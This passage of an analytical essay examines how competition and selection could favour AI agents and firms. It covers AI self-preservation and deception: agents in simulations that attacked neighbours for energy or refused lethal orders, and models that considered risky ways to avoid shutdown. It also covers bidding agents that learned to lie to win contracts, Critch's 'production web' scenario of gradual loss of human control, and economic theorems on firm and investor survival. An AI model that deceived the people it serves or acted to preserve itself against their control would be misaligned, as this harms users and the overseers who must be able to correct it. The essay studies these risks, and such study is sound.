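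The experiment also falls short of evolution because El and Zou trained each model for a single round, in which only its messages competed. A model that lost a contest still existed afterwards, and a model that won did not get more copies or computing power. The trait that spread was deception, and nothing in the set-up could have rewarded persistence or growth. Nobody bought the product either, so no customer could discover that the case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

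Selection among developers could still follow if firms adopt such models to keep up with each other. The election results suggest what might happen. Llama trained with text feedback won 54.9% of the votes against the untrained model, but only 51.6% against Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning. Both trained models invented figures in 6.41% of their speeches, up from 5.08% before training. If both campaigns trained their models, most of the advantage would cancel out, but voters would still read more invented figures.

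### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

Later experiments let the competing agents learn for themselves. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, and a client played by GPT-4o saw only the bidders' claims. After a contest, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Even without explicit permission to deceive, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing false claims rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and lied in more of their turns.

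Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that rare alternatives can't displace it once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no honest newcomers entered a deceptive population. The models were also dishonest from the start, with at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of their opening bids. When Ying and colleagues steered agents towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, although an automated auditor still found false claims in about 40% of its turns.

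The stronger evidence is that deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations. Qwen developed strategies in one scenario and tried them in nine others, where the deceptive strategy won in all nine and the honest one in six. Still, the deception looks more like a result of instrumental reasoning than of selection. The agents worked out how to win, and Gemini, with no steering towards deceit, explicitly decided to lie in 80% of its turns.

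*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports that bargaining agents used strategic deception in simulated sales, and warns of the same risk where companies train agents to maximise financial gain. Market rules can reduce deception. In the simulated online market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), warrants (guarantees behind sellers' claims) cut deception almost to zero when sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts. In a price war, however, sellers deceived buyers about as often with warrants as with reputation scores alone. This was one simulation, but it suggests that a safeguard that works when sellers are struggling financially may fail when the pressure comes from a rival.

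### Agents that need energy to stay in the simulation

Unlike these agents, those in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) could die. They lived on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple agents competing for food. Staying put used 1 unit of energy, moving used 2 and reproducing used 150, while a food source supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. It could also share energy with its neighbours, or kill one and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules without telling the agent to survive or giving it any other aim.

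Masumori and Ikegami found that when food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. They then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and both Gemini models in 50%. The two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The GPT-4.1 models didn't attack either, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive. Killing gained an agent very little, because 20 extra units of energy were enough for only ten moves and there was no food to find.

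In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone, after a warning that anyone who stepped in the poison would die soon. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the path was safe, but obeyed in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Refusing might reflect a goal of surviving, but an agent whose only goal is to collect treasure would also have reason to refuse, since it can't collect anything once it is dead.

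Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had six trials, with GPT-4o attacking in five without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials under both prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the game prompt.

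Such sensitivity is a general problem for simulated societies, though *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) notes that it has rarely been studied systematically. Other survival tests have had mixed results. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put models into 1,000 scenarios involving threats such as shutdown, and most of the models considered risky ways to preserve themselves. *The Energy Society* (2026) deducted resources from agents for every piece of text they produced, and the smaller agents were unexpectedly resilient when resources were scarce. As in Tierra, scarcity may sometimes favour whatever needs the least computation to run.

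### Selection, reasoning or imitation

Masumori and Ikegami attribute their results to imitation. People often write about staying alive, so a model that learns to predict human text also learns how people behave when their lives are in danger. This is a third way for AI systems to come to seek survival, and it requires neither competition between systems nor a goal that survival would help achieve.

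Selection within the simulation can't explain the attacks. Parents and offspring ran on the same model with the same basic instructions, so a violent parent had no evident way to pass on its violence. Instrumental reasoning explains part of what happened. Before one attack, an agent wrote that taking its neighbour's energy "may be the only way to survive", so it saw the attack as a means to survival. Nobody had given the agent the goal of surviving, but it could have acquired that goal by imitation.

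*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, and more text about good behaviour cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A similar study of survival could remove some of the survival stories from one model's training data and compare its attack rate with that of an otherwise identical model. This would be difficult, since such stories appear in most history and fiction.

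Changing the words of the prompt would be much easier. An experimenter could call energy "the counter" and death "leaving the grid" while keeping all the numbers the same. An agent that reasons from the rules should behave as before, while one that imitates people in danger should attack less often. Masumori and Ikegami tried a small version of this by replacing "attack and kill" with milder phrases. The agents behaved much the same, but the prompt presumably still told them that they could die.

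An experimenter could test for instrumental reasoning by giving an agent a task and letting it know that an identical agent will complete the task if the first one runs out of energy. An agent that wants to survive only to finish the task would then have no reason to kill, as Bostrom's point about copies implies. An agent that still attacks is probably following a habit acquired from human text or from selection.

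A test of selection needs many generations. Agents with different written strategies could share one grid, with offspring inheriting their parent's strategy with small changes. In a control run, the same number of agents would die each round, but at random. If attacking or hoarding became common only when energy decided who died, selection would be the cause. Imitation would probably still matter, because the strategies would come from a model trained on human text, and selection can only spread strategies that already exist. One obstacle is cost. Masumori and Ikegami used only GPT-4o-mini in their unrestricted reproduction experiment because the growing population made the model calls too expensive.

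## Firms that survive without aiming at profit

Economists debated selection among firms long before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) rejected the textbook assumption that managers choose the most profitable action, because nobody can identify that action when the future is uncertain. Each action has several possible outcomes, and one action may offer a higher average profit than another but also a greater risk of loss. A manager can prefer one of them but cannot know in advance which will earn the most. Alchian therefore proposed to explain how firms behave by looking at which firms survive in the market.

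### What the market keeps

A firm can carry on if it earns more than it spends and eventually closes if it keeps losing money, whether its manager is clever, lucky or mistaken. To survive, it only has to do better than its actual rivals, not earn as much as it possibly could. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

In his best-known example, thousands of travellers drive out of Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will eventually be, although no traveller planned anything. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves there too, because drivers stranded on that road can refuel and continue.

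Alchian reasoned about wages in the same way. Suppose wages rise and every manager tells a researcher that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already use little labour now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. The researcher would not have learned of this change from the managers' answers. By the same logic, if AI agents become much cheaper than staff, the average company could come to depend on them even if no company changed its policy.

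Luck can also make survivors look wiser than they are. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are level again. By Alchian's figures, a hundred or so of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. A standard approximation gives slightly fewer, about 80 and 8. A company that has lasted a century may likewise have been lucky, and we can't rule that out without knowing how many companies started alongside it.

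The Chicago travellers don't copy one another, so the example shows sorting without reproduction. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) argues that Alchian's "natural selection" was really a statistical argument, shaped by his work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military. Alchian noted the similarity to statistical physics.

But Alchian also described how companies imitate whatever successful companies seem to have in common, such as a customary markup on costs. They often imitate badly, and some of the mistakes work better than the original. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. He did not think this process had to lead to the best possible firm, just as a near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the heap,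 because it would first have to go down.

### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's objections

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits, which Alchian had wanted to replace. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they did so, just as a botanist may treat the leaves of a tree as if each had sought out the most sunlight. In his account, a firm that behaves like a maximiser will prosper and expand, while one that doesn't will lose resources. Natural selection, he wrote, "thus helps to validate the hypothesis".

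*Special Issue Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on evolutionary ideas in business strategy, points out that Friedman's claim goes further than Alchian's. Suppose the best possible method would earn 10% a year on a firm's capital, but nobody has tried it, and existing firms earn between 2% and 6%. Alchian would expect the firms earning 6% to gain ground. Friedman's claim requires that some firm already uses something close to the 10% method, because the market can't select a method that no firm has tried.

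Friedman's argument also gives little evidence of what managers want. *A Tale of Two Classics* illustrates this with sunflowers, which turn towards the sun because selection favoured plants that did. Selection explains why the trait exists, but the physical mechanism that bends the stem is a separate matter and need not resemble that explanation. Likewise, the manager of a firm that behaves like a profit-maximiser may be motivated by something else, such as wanting to impress his father.

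In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter asked what would have to be true for Friedman's process to work. His questions are mostly about heredity. A firm's behaviour has to persist, because a firm that chose its prices at random and happened to choose well this year has no advantage next year. The firm also has to use its profits to expand, which some owners won't want to do, and its new branches have to behave like the old ones. Rivals can only imitate what they understand, and if the firm succeeded by accident, even its own managers may not know what to copy. Where competition is weak, a wasteful firm can last for decades.

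Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) re-examined Winter's conditions in the light of later evolutionary theory and questioned what "maximising" means. A maximiser would adjust if prices changed, but until then it may behave exactly as a firm with a fixed habit does, so selection can't favour one over the other. By the time prices change, most firms in the population may have fixed habits.

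### Routines as a firm's inheritance

Winter and the economist Richard Nelson later proposed an answer to Winter's question about heredity. In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, firms inherit routines, which are settled ways of hiring, ordering stock, setting prices or deciding how much to invest. In their models, a firm keeps its routines while profits are good enough and searches for better ones when they aren't. Profitable firms invest and grow, so their routines account for more of the industry's output. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter judged that the issues behind the book were still very much alive.

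Routines can hold knowledge that no individual has. Levinthal (2012) quotes Winter's remark that nobody in a large firm knows what is going on. The firm can still "know" how to make its product as long as "each individual knows his job when the firm is employing that technique". This is one reason routines are hard to copy, since a rival that hires away one engineer gets only a small part of the knowledge.

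The analogy with biology is loose. Firms rarely have offspring, and managers look for improvements on purpose, much like the individuals in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian model. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) try to tighten the analogy by separating what is copied from what competes. On their account, habits and routines replicate, while firms are "interactors" through which the environment acts on those habits and routines. The distinction has practical importance for a company that runs on AI, because a successful set of instructions could spread to a hundred companies even if the company that wrote it went bankrupt.

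AI could also remove most of the obstacles Winter described. If agents do the work, the routines are prompts, code and model weights, and a new branch can start with exact copies of them. Carl Shulman considered an extreme version, in which an organisation consists of copies of one emulated human mind, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Every copy starts with the same motives and loyalties. The organisation could test these thoroughly in one copy, and the copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time to keep them from drifting apart. Nobody can build such a mind today, but the point about heredity also applies to copies of AI agents. A firm staffed by copies can pass on what its staff aim at as well as how they work, which a human firm does only imperfectly through hiring and training.

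### Which firms survive

Economists have measured selection among firms with data on individual companies and factories. Much of this work uses productivity, the amount a firm produces from given inputs. *Firm Dynamics and Productivity*, a review by John Haltiwanger, reports the common findings that productivity differs widely between firms in the same narrow industry and that more productive firms are more likely to survive and grow.

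Selection favours productive firms, yet it leaves plenty of unproductive ones in business. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry typically gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If selection worked as quickly as Friedman's argument suggests, gaps that large should not last.

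Most studies had to measure productivity by revenue because they lacked data on prices, so they could not separate a plant's efficiency from the price it can charge. Suppose two concrete plants use identical inputs. One produces 110 loads and sells them at 95 each, earning 10,450. The other produces 100 loads and sells them at 105 each, earning 10,500. Measured by revenue, the plants look nearly identical, although the first is 10% more efficient and the second can charge about 10% more, perhaps because it is nearer to its customers.

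Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from demand by studying eleven fairly uniform products, including ready-mixed concrete, for which they could observe both quantities and prices. Plants with higher physical productivity charged lower prices, while plants with higher revenue productivity charged higher ones. Efficiency and demand each helped plants survive, and earlier studies had understated both effects by confounding them.

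So the market selects for profitability, and efficiency is only one way to be profitable. A firm can also survive because customers like it, can't easily go elsewhere or don't know about a cheaper rival. This matters for AI because a company might keep an agent that is good at retaining customers even if another agent does better work, as OpenAI kept GPT-4o for users who were fond of it.

Maximising profits can even reduce a firm's chance of surviving. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) studied firms that maximise the value of payments to their owners, who prefer to be paid sooner. They proved that such a firm is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that follow other policies have a chance of lasting for ever. After a long enough time, practically none of the surviving firms are ones that maximised profits in this sense.

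In a simple model, two firms each start with reserves of 3. Each year, each firm has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and otherwise loses 1, and it closes when its reserves reach zero. The owners of the first firm withdraw everything above 3. It lasts about 21 years on average, and fewer than one in 200 such firms would last a century. The second firm pays its owners nothing, which gives it a 70% chance of never closing. A population of both kinds would eventually consist almost entirely of firms that keep their gains, even though this serves the owners badly and nobody needs to have planned for the firms to outlive their owners.

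Research on firms comes closest here to the conclusion that worries Hendrycks, because selection favours persistence and the gathering of resources over the interests of the people the firm is supposed to serve. Real owners can usually stop this by demanding dividends or selling the company. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the work on firms alongside theorems about which investors survive.

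### Why corporations evolve poorly

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that corporations evolve in any strong sense. He agreed that they compete, have limited resources, occasionally spin off new companies and sometimes die. But he argued that selection can only accumulate if the new companies resemble their parents. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied into a spin-off.

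Poor copying limits the gains that selection can build up. Suppose selection improves some trait by one unit in each generation, but the next generation keeps only half of everything gained so far. The inherited gain then levels off at one unit. If each generation keeps 90%, the gain levels off at 9 units, and if it keeps 99.9%, at 999. DNA copying errors are so rare that each generation keeps far more than 99.9%.

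Corporations have also had little time to evolve. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can another gene that depends on it start to spread. Corporations are at most ten generations old. He concluded that people design the complex features of corporations, and that bankruptcy adds only a little selection afterwards. He compared this to stars. Long-lived stars are more likely to be visible in the night sky, but they don't pass on their longevity, so we shouldn't expect stars to evolve ways of burning longer.

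A reader replied in the comments that selection can have dramatic results without building anything complicated. Suppose somebody makes self-copying nanodevices with a separate circuit that stops them copying. If a single mutation disables that circuit in one device, its descendants could end up everywhere. The same is true of companies that run on AI. People have already designed agents that can negotiate, write code and manage accounts, so selection only has to favour the companies whose agents have the fewest restrictions.

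Another commenter noted, as Alchian had, that a corporation's successful idea can spread to other corporations without any reproduction. A third was sceptical, claiming that American manufacturers had been slow to adopt statistical quality control, a proven way to reduce defects, even though its advocates promoted it from the 1930s to the 1980s. If he was right, imitation between human firms can take decades even when the idea is public and profitable.

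### How fast selection could work

Yudkowsky's question about corporations was how much selection pressure there is, and for growth rates the answer takes one line. If one type of firm grows by a factor *a* each period and another by a factor *b*, the ratio between them grows by *a*/*b*. To go from a tenth of the total to half, the faster type must go from one-ninth of the other's size to equal size, so the number of periods is

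**t = log 9 / log(a/b)**

If one type grows 5% a year and the other 4%, this gives about 230 years. The slower type would have grown more than 8,000-fold by then, so we can't take the figure as a forecast. But it shows that a small advantage in growth has little effect on any timescale that matters to a regulator. With a 50% advantage in each generation, the same shift takes between five and six generations.

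The right figure for firms run by AI depends mostly on what is being copied. Inside one company, agents can multiply almost as fast as the company can rent computers. If managers keep the better half of the agents and replace the rest, an advantage of 50% per generation is quite possible. With a new generation every month, agents with that advantage would go from a tenth of the total to half within six months.

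Whole companies are slower, because they need customers, capital, electricity and permits as well as software. Even in industries that sell simple commodities, new factories tend to start small and take years to build up demand. If companies run by AI grew 20% a year while others grew 4%, they would need about 15 years to go from a tenth of the market to half. This is only a guess, but it seems more reasonable than either 230 years or six months. Fifteen years would leave governments time to respond, but less than they often take to agree on a treaty.

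The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts. Human-run firms could buy the same agents, and then the difference in growth would disappear. AI would have spread through the whole economy faster than the formula predicts, without AI-run companies displacing anyone.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described an economy in which this has happened in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, software companies sell competing "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do most of their work, and companies that let it do so outperform the rest. Companies automate jobs further up the hierarchy, eventually including the chief executive's. Fully automated companies then trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls the production web.

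Each company in the web roughly aims to produce as much as it can in its sector. Its real objectives are encoded in the parameters of its software, which developers tuned for good business results early in the boom. People gradually realise that nobody can tell whether the web's activity is good for them, but by then they depend on it for basic needs. The companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, until people can no longer survive.

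No single system steers this process. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because the outcome doesn't depend on which agents carry it out. If one company stopped expanding, others would take over its customers. The process works like Alchian's market, but without human managers, and it leads to a loss of control even though no system plans to take over.

The story's weak point is that people would still own the shares, at least at first, and could tell software that served them to leave the drinking water alone. But Critch's outcome might not require software that stops serving its owners, because the owners may profit from the harm. Suppose a company with 1,000 shareholders can earn $1 million by draining a reservoir, which costs ten million people $1 each. The damage is ten times the profit, yet each shareholder gains $1,000 and loses $1. Software that does what those shareholders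 want would drain the reservoir, and a thousand such companies could do great harm while each served its owners.

Economists know this problem well, and governments deal with it through taxes, property rights and bans. Whether the web could escape these controls depends on how much political influence its companies have. Such influence is also how widespread growth-seeking could lead to a loss of control, a step that Alchian's argument about firms didn't need. The companies' final goals needn't converge, since companies with very different parameters could all expand in the same way.

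### Does competition wear down restraint?

There is now a little evidence about whether competition makes AI developers give up caution. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

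This supports the view that competition erodes restraint, since the new condition refers to competitors directly. At most one developer can have a significant lead over the rest, so if every developer adopted the condition, nobody would pause in a close race, when hurried developers are most likely to make mistakes.

But Anthropic's managers changed the rule in advance because they anticipated the harm a pause would do to the company. No less careful rival had taken its market, so this was not selection among firms. In the Price equation, a firm's change in its own behaviour belongs to the copying part. Competition can therefore act through the reasoning of people who expect to lose, long before it eliminates any firm, and much faster than the 230 years or even the 15 years calculated above.

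Seven months later, public statements pointed the other way. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own delay.

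These statements deserve less weight than the February change. Outside evaluators may discover a problem, but they don't slow anything down by themselves, and the step that would do so needs everybody's agreement. Still, the episode shows that competitors can see the trap they are in and try to get out of it together, which travellers choosing roads at random cannot do. A rival that matches a safety commitment also removes the disadvantage of having made it first.

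Yudkowsky's post explains that agreement matters so much because selection depends on relative fitness. A "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction becomes no more common, because every other member of the species benefits equally. Similarly, a developer whose caution prevents an industry-wide disaster bears the burden of that caution alone, while its rivals share the benefit.

In the example that followed Price's equation, the developer that reset its acquisitive agents ended up with about a quarter as many agents as a rival that didn't. If both had agreed to reset at the same rate, they would have stayed level. Such an agreement slows developers' growth without making any of them fall behind, and as in Alchian's race, somebody can still win at the slower speed. It holds only while each can check that the other is complying, since a developer that secretly stopped resetting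 would pull ahead as quickly as the rival in the example did.

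## Investors who survive in asset markets: what selection provably favours

The market selection hypothesis extends Friedman's claim about firms to investors. It holds that traders who judge the future accurately win money from those who don't, so accurate traders should eventually own nearly everything. For investors, economists have proved when this happens and when it doesn't.

Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) surveys the proofs, including their own from 1992 and 2006. In the 1992 paper, traders follow rules for how much wealth to invest and how to divide it among assets. If everyone saves the same fraction, the traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. These traders divide their money in proportion to the true probabilities. If nobody invests this way, a trader with accurate beliefs can lose to one with mistaken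 beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader knows this but puts 75% of her money on heads and the rest on tails, while another believes the chance is 55% and splits his money 55/45. Over many flips, the mistaken trader's wealth typically grows about 5% per flip relative to the accurate trader's.

In Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If they are equally patient and some of them predict accurately, only the accurate traders survive. Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem extends this result to a much wider class of markets.

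### The set-up

The traders live forever. In each period, one of several states occurs, such as heads or tails, with probabilities that never change. Before each period, traders can buy, for each state, an asset that pays one unit if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. They can therefore bet on or insure against any state, which is what economists mean by complete markets. The total amount available to consume stays between a fixed minimum and maximum.

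Traders differ in three ways:

- their beliefs, ρᵢ, which are the probabilities that trader i gives to the states;
- their discount factor, βᵢ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the trader values consumption in the next period compared with this one;
- their payoff function, uᵢ, which turns an amount of consumption into a level of satisfaction.

The payoff function includes the trader's attitude to risk. If her satisfaction rises much more slowly as consumption grows, a loss lowers it much more than an equal gain raises it, so she avoids gambles. The theorem allows any payoff function for which each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the last and the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption falls to zero. A trader vanishes if her consumption shrinks towards zero and otherwise survives.

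### Deriving the survival condition

When markets are complete, traders keep trading until no exchange could benefit one of them without hurting another. At that point, for every date *t* and every history of states up to then,

**λᵢ · βᵢᵗ · pᵢ · uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the same for every trader i**

Here pᵢ is the probability that trader i gave to the history that occurred, cᵢ is her consumption, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is her marginal utility, the value to her of one more unit of consumption. The weight λᵢ is fixed and reflects how much wealth she started with.

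Comparing two traders, i and j, gives

**uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = (λⱼ/λᵢ) · (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ · (pⱼ/pᵢ)**

Now take logarithms and divide by *t*. The fixed weights fade to nothing. In the long run each state occurs as often as its true probability, ρₛ, implies, so the part that depends on beliefs settles at the difference between the two traders' errors. The error is the relative entropy,

**Iᵢ = Σₛ ρₛ · log(ρₛ/ρᵢₛ)**

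which is zero for a trader with exactly the right probabilities and positive for everyone else. What remains is the difference between the traders' survival indices, where

**sᵢ = log βᵢ − Iᵢ**

If trader i has the lower index, the ratio of her marginal utility to trader j's grows without limit. Trader j can never consume more than the fixed maximum, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. Trader i's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if her consumption shrinks to zero.

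The payoff function doesn't affect who survives, because a trader's consumption goes to zero whenever their marginal utility grows without limit, whatever the function's exact shape. Attitude to risk affects only how fast this happens. If both traders' marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, the same difference in indices takes twice as long to have its effect as it does with logarithmic utility.

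### Two examples with logarithmic utility

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption. Each period, the ratio of two traders' consumption is therefore multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors and by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened.

If two traders have the same beliefs but discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, the more patient one spends 4% of her wealth each period and the other spends 5% of his. The ratio of her consumption to his grows by a factor of 0.96/0.95, or about 1%, each period. It is 2.8 times its starting value after 100 periods and about 35,000 times after 1,000. If they start with equal consumption, she accounts for 99% of their joint consumption after about 440 periods.

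The earlier coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, can illustrate an error in beliefs. One trader knows the odds and another thinks the coin is fair. They are equally patient and start with equal wealth. The accurate trader puts 60% of her investment on heads and the mistaken one puts 50%. The price of the asset that pays on heads is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, 0.55. If the coin lands heads, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or about 55%. If it lands tails, her share falls to 0.5 × 0.4/0.45, or about 44%.

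The ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails. The mistaken trader's relative entropy is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) = 0.020, so his wealth typically falls about 2% a period relative to hers. To keep up, he would need a discount factor about 2% higher, such as 0.969 against her 0.95. If hers is above 0.98, he can't keep up, because discount factors must be below 1.

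Luck can hide a difference of this size for a long time. The mistaken trader still has about an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 flips, and less than a 0.1% chance after 1,000. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives similar results for an agent who overestimates the economy's growth by a tenth of its volatility. The accurate rival has a 76% chance of holding the larger share after 200 periods and a 99% chance after 2,000.

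The wealth shares in the coin example change exactly as a statistician's confidence in rival theories would, so Blume and Easley describe the market as a Bayesian learner. The economist Thomas Norman makes the link to evolution explicit. When investors have logarithmic utility and beliefs that depend only on the current state, their consumption shares follow the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for a population in which each type grows in proportion to its advantage over the average.

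Selection in such a market can only favour beliefs that some trader already holds. If no one's beliefs are correct, then among equally patient traders the wealth goes to whoever is least wrong. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a trader who believes the chance is 50% and one who believes it is 69.5% are almost equally wrong. If they were exactly equally wrong, neither would vanish, and the price would swing between their beliefs forever as their wealth shifted. A more patient trader can also outlast a more accurate one. A trader with a discount factor of 0.98 who thinks the coin is fair will outlast one who knows the odds but has a discount factor of 0.95, and heads will then stay underpriced permanently.

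### Algorithms that learn to invest

Many traders are now programs that learn from results. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, asked which kinds of learner survive when they compete. They measured each learner's regret, which is how much less its wealth has grown than it would have under the best single fixed strategy. Computer scientists usually count a learner as successful if its average regret per period shrinks to zero.

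That is not enough to survive, because a learner survives only if its total regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. For example, if one learner's total regret after *T* periods is log *T* and another's is 2 · log *T*, their average shortfalls after 1,000 periods are only 0.7% and 1.4% a period, and both are still shrinking. But if they started with equal wealth, the second now has a thousandth as much as the first.

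A Bayesian learner, which starts with a list of possible models and shifts its confidence between them as results arrive, drives out such learners if its list is finite and includes the true model. If the true model is missing, Easley and colleagues prove that the Bayesian vanishes instead, however small its error. The proof doesn't guarantee that this happens quickly. A Bayesian whose model puts the chance of heads at 59% when it is really 60% loses only about 0.02% a flip, so it would stay ahead of a learner with regret of log *T* for roughly 50,000 flips. Easley and colleagues suggest following the Bayesian strategy but switching to the more robust learner if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

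### What this means for final goals

Patience is the only one of a trader's preferences that affects the survival index. Consumption in the model can stand for whatever a trader spends wealth on, such as building cathedrals, running animal shelters or making paperclips. Traders with these different goals have the same index if they are equally patient and equally accurate, and none of them drives out the others.

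The discount factor is part of a final goal, though, because it measures how much a trader cares about later results for their own sake. Selection does narrow goals in that one respect. A trader that wants animals sheltered this year has to spend its money this year, while one that cares almost as much about animals a century from now can invest most of it. Selection favours the second kind of goal, but goals that can wait can be about almost anything.

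This neutrality depends on how well the traders reason. Each works out how much saving and betting serves its own goal, so instrumental reasoning has largely shaped their choices before the market moves any wealth. In the 1992 model, traders may follow rules that involve no reasoning, and the market selects among those rules. Blume and Easley compare the rules to phenotypes, an organism's observable traits. Any motive that produces the winning rule does equally well.

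The theorem also leaves out a kind of agent that often appears in discussions of AI risk, one that values the millionth paperclip as much as the first. Offered even odds on the 60% coin, this agent would stake everything on heads each time, because that bet gains 20% per flip on average. Ten flips would multiply its wealth sixfold on average, but it would have only a 0.6% chance of having anything left.

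In 1991 De Long and colleagues argued that overconfident traders could still prosper as a group, because a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this works only if the group is infinitely large. Suppose 1,000 paperclip maximisers each repeatedly bet all their money, at even odds, on a coin that wins 60% of the time. After ten flips, about six of them still have money, and the group has about six times its starting wealth. After twenty, there is a 96% chance that they are all broke.

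### Growing economies favour goals that always need more

The theorem assumes that total wealth has an upper limit. If the economy grows without limit, Blume and Easley show that the payoff function matters again. Let γᵢ measure how quickly trader i's marginal utility falls as consumption rises, with γ = 1 for logarithmic utility, and let *g* be the economy's growth rate. The survival index becomes

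**sᵢ = log βᵢ − Iᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) · g**

At 2% growth, a trader with γ = 3 has an index 0.04 lower than an equally patient and accurate trader with logarithmic utility. That is twice the disadvantage of mistaking the 60% coin for a fair one. Her index is lower because she spends more now, expecting to be richer later, when an extra unit of consumption will be worth much less to her. Blume and Easley point out that this would happen even in an economy with no risk, so it is misleading to call it an effect of her attitude to risk.

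Growth therefore makes selection act on the shape of final goals as well as on patience. Traders whose goals still benefit substantially from extra resources gain wealth share from traders whose goals are nearly satisfied. Those who lose share need not become poor. If the trader with logarithmic utility already has nearly all the wealth, 100 periods of 2% growth multiply his consumption by about 7.4, while hers still nearly doubles.

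Attitude to risk can also return without growth. Massari finds that in an economy with very many different traders, it affects which groups survive.

### Missing assets and different preferences

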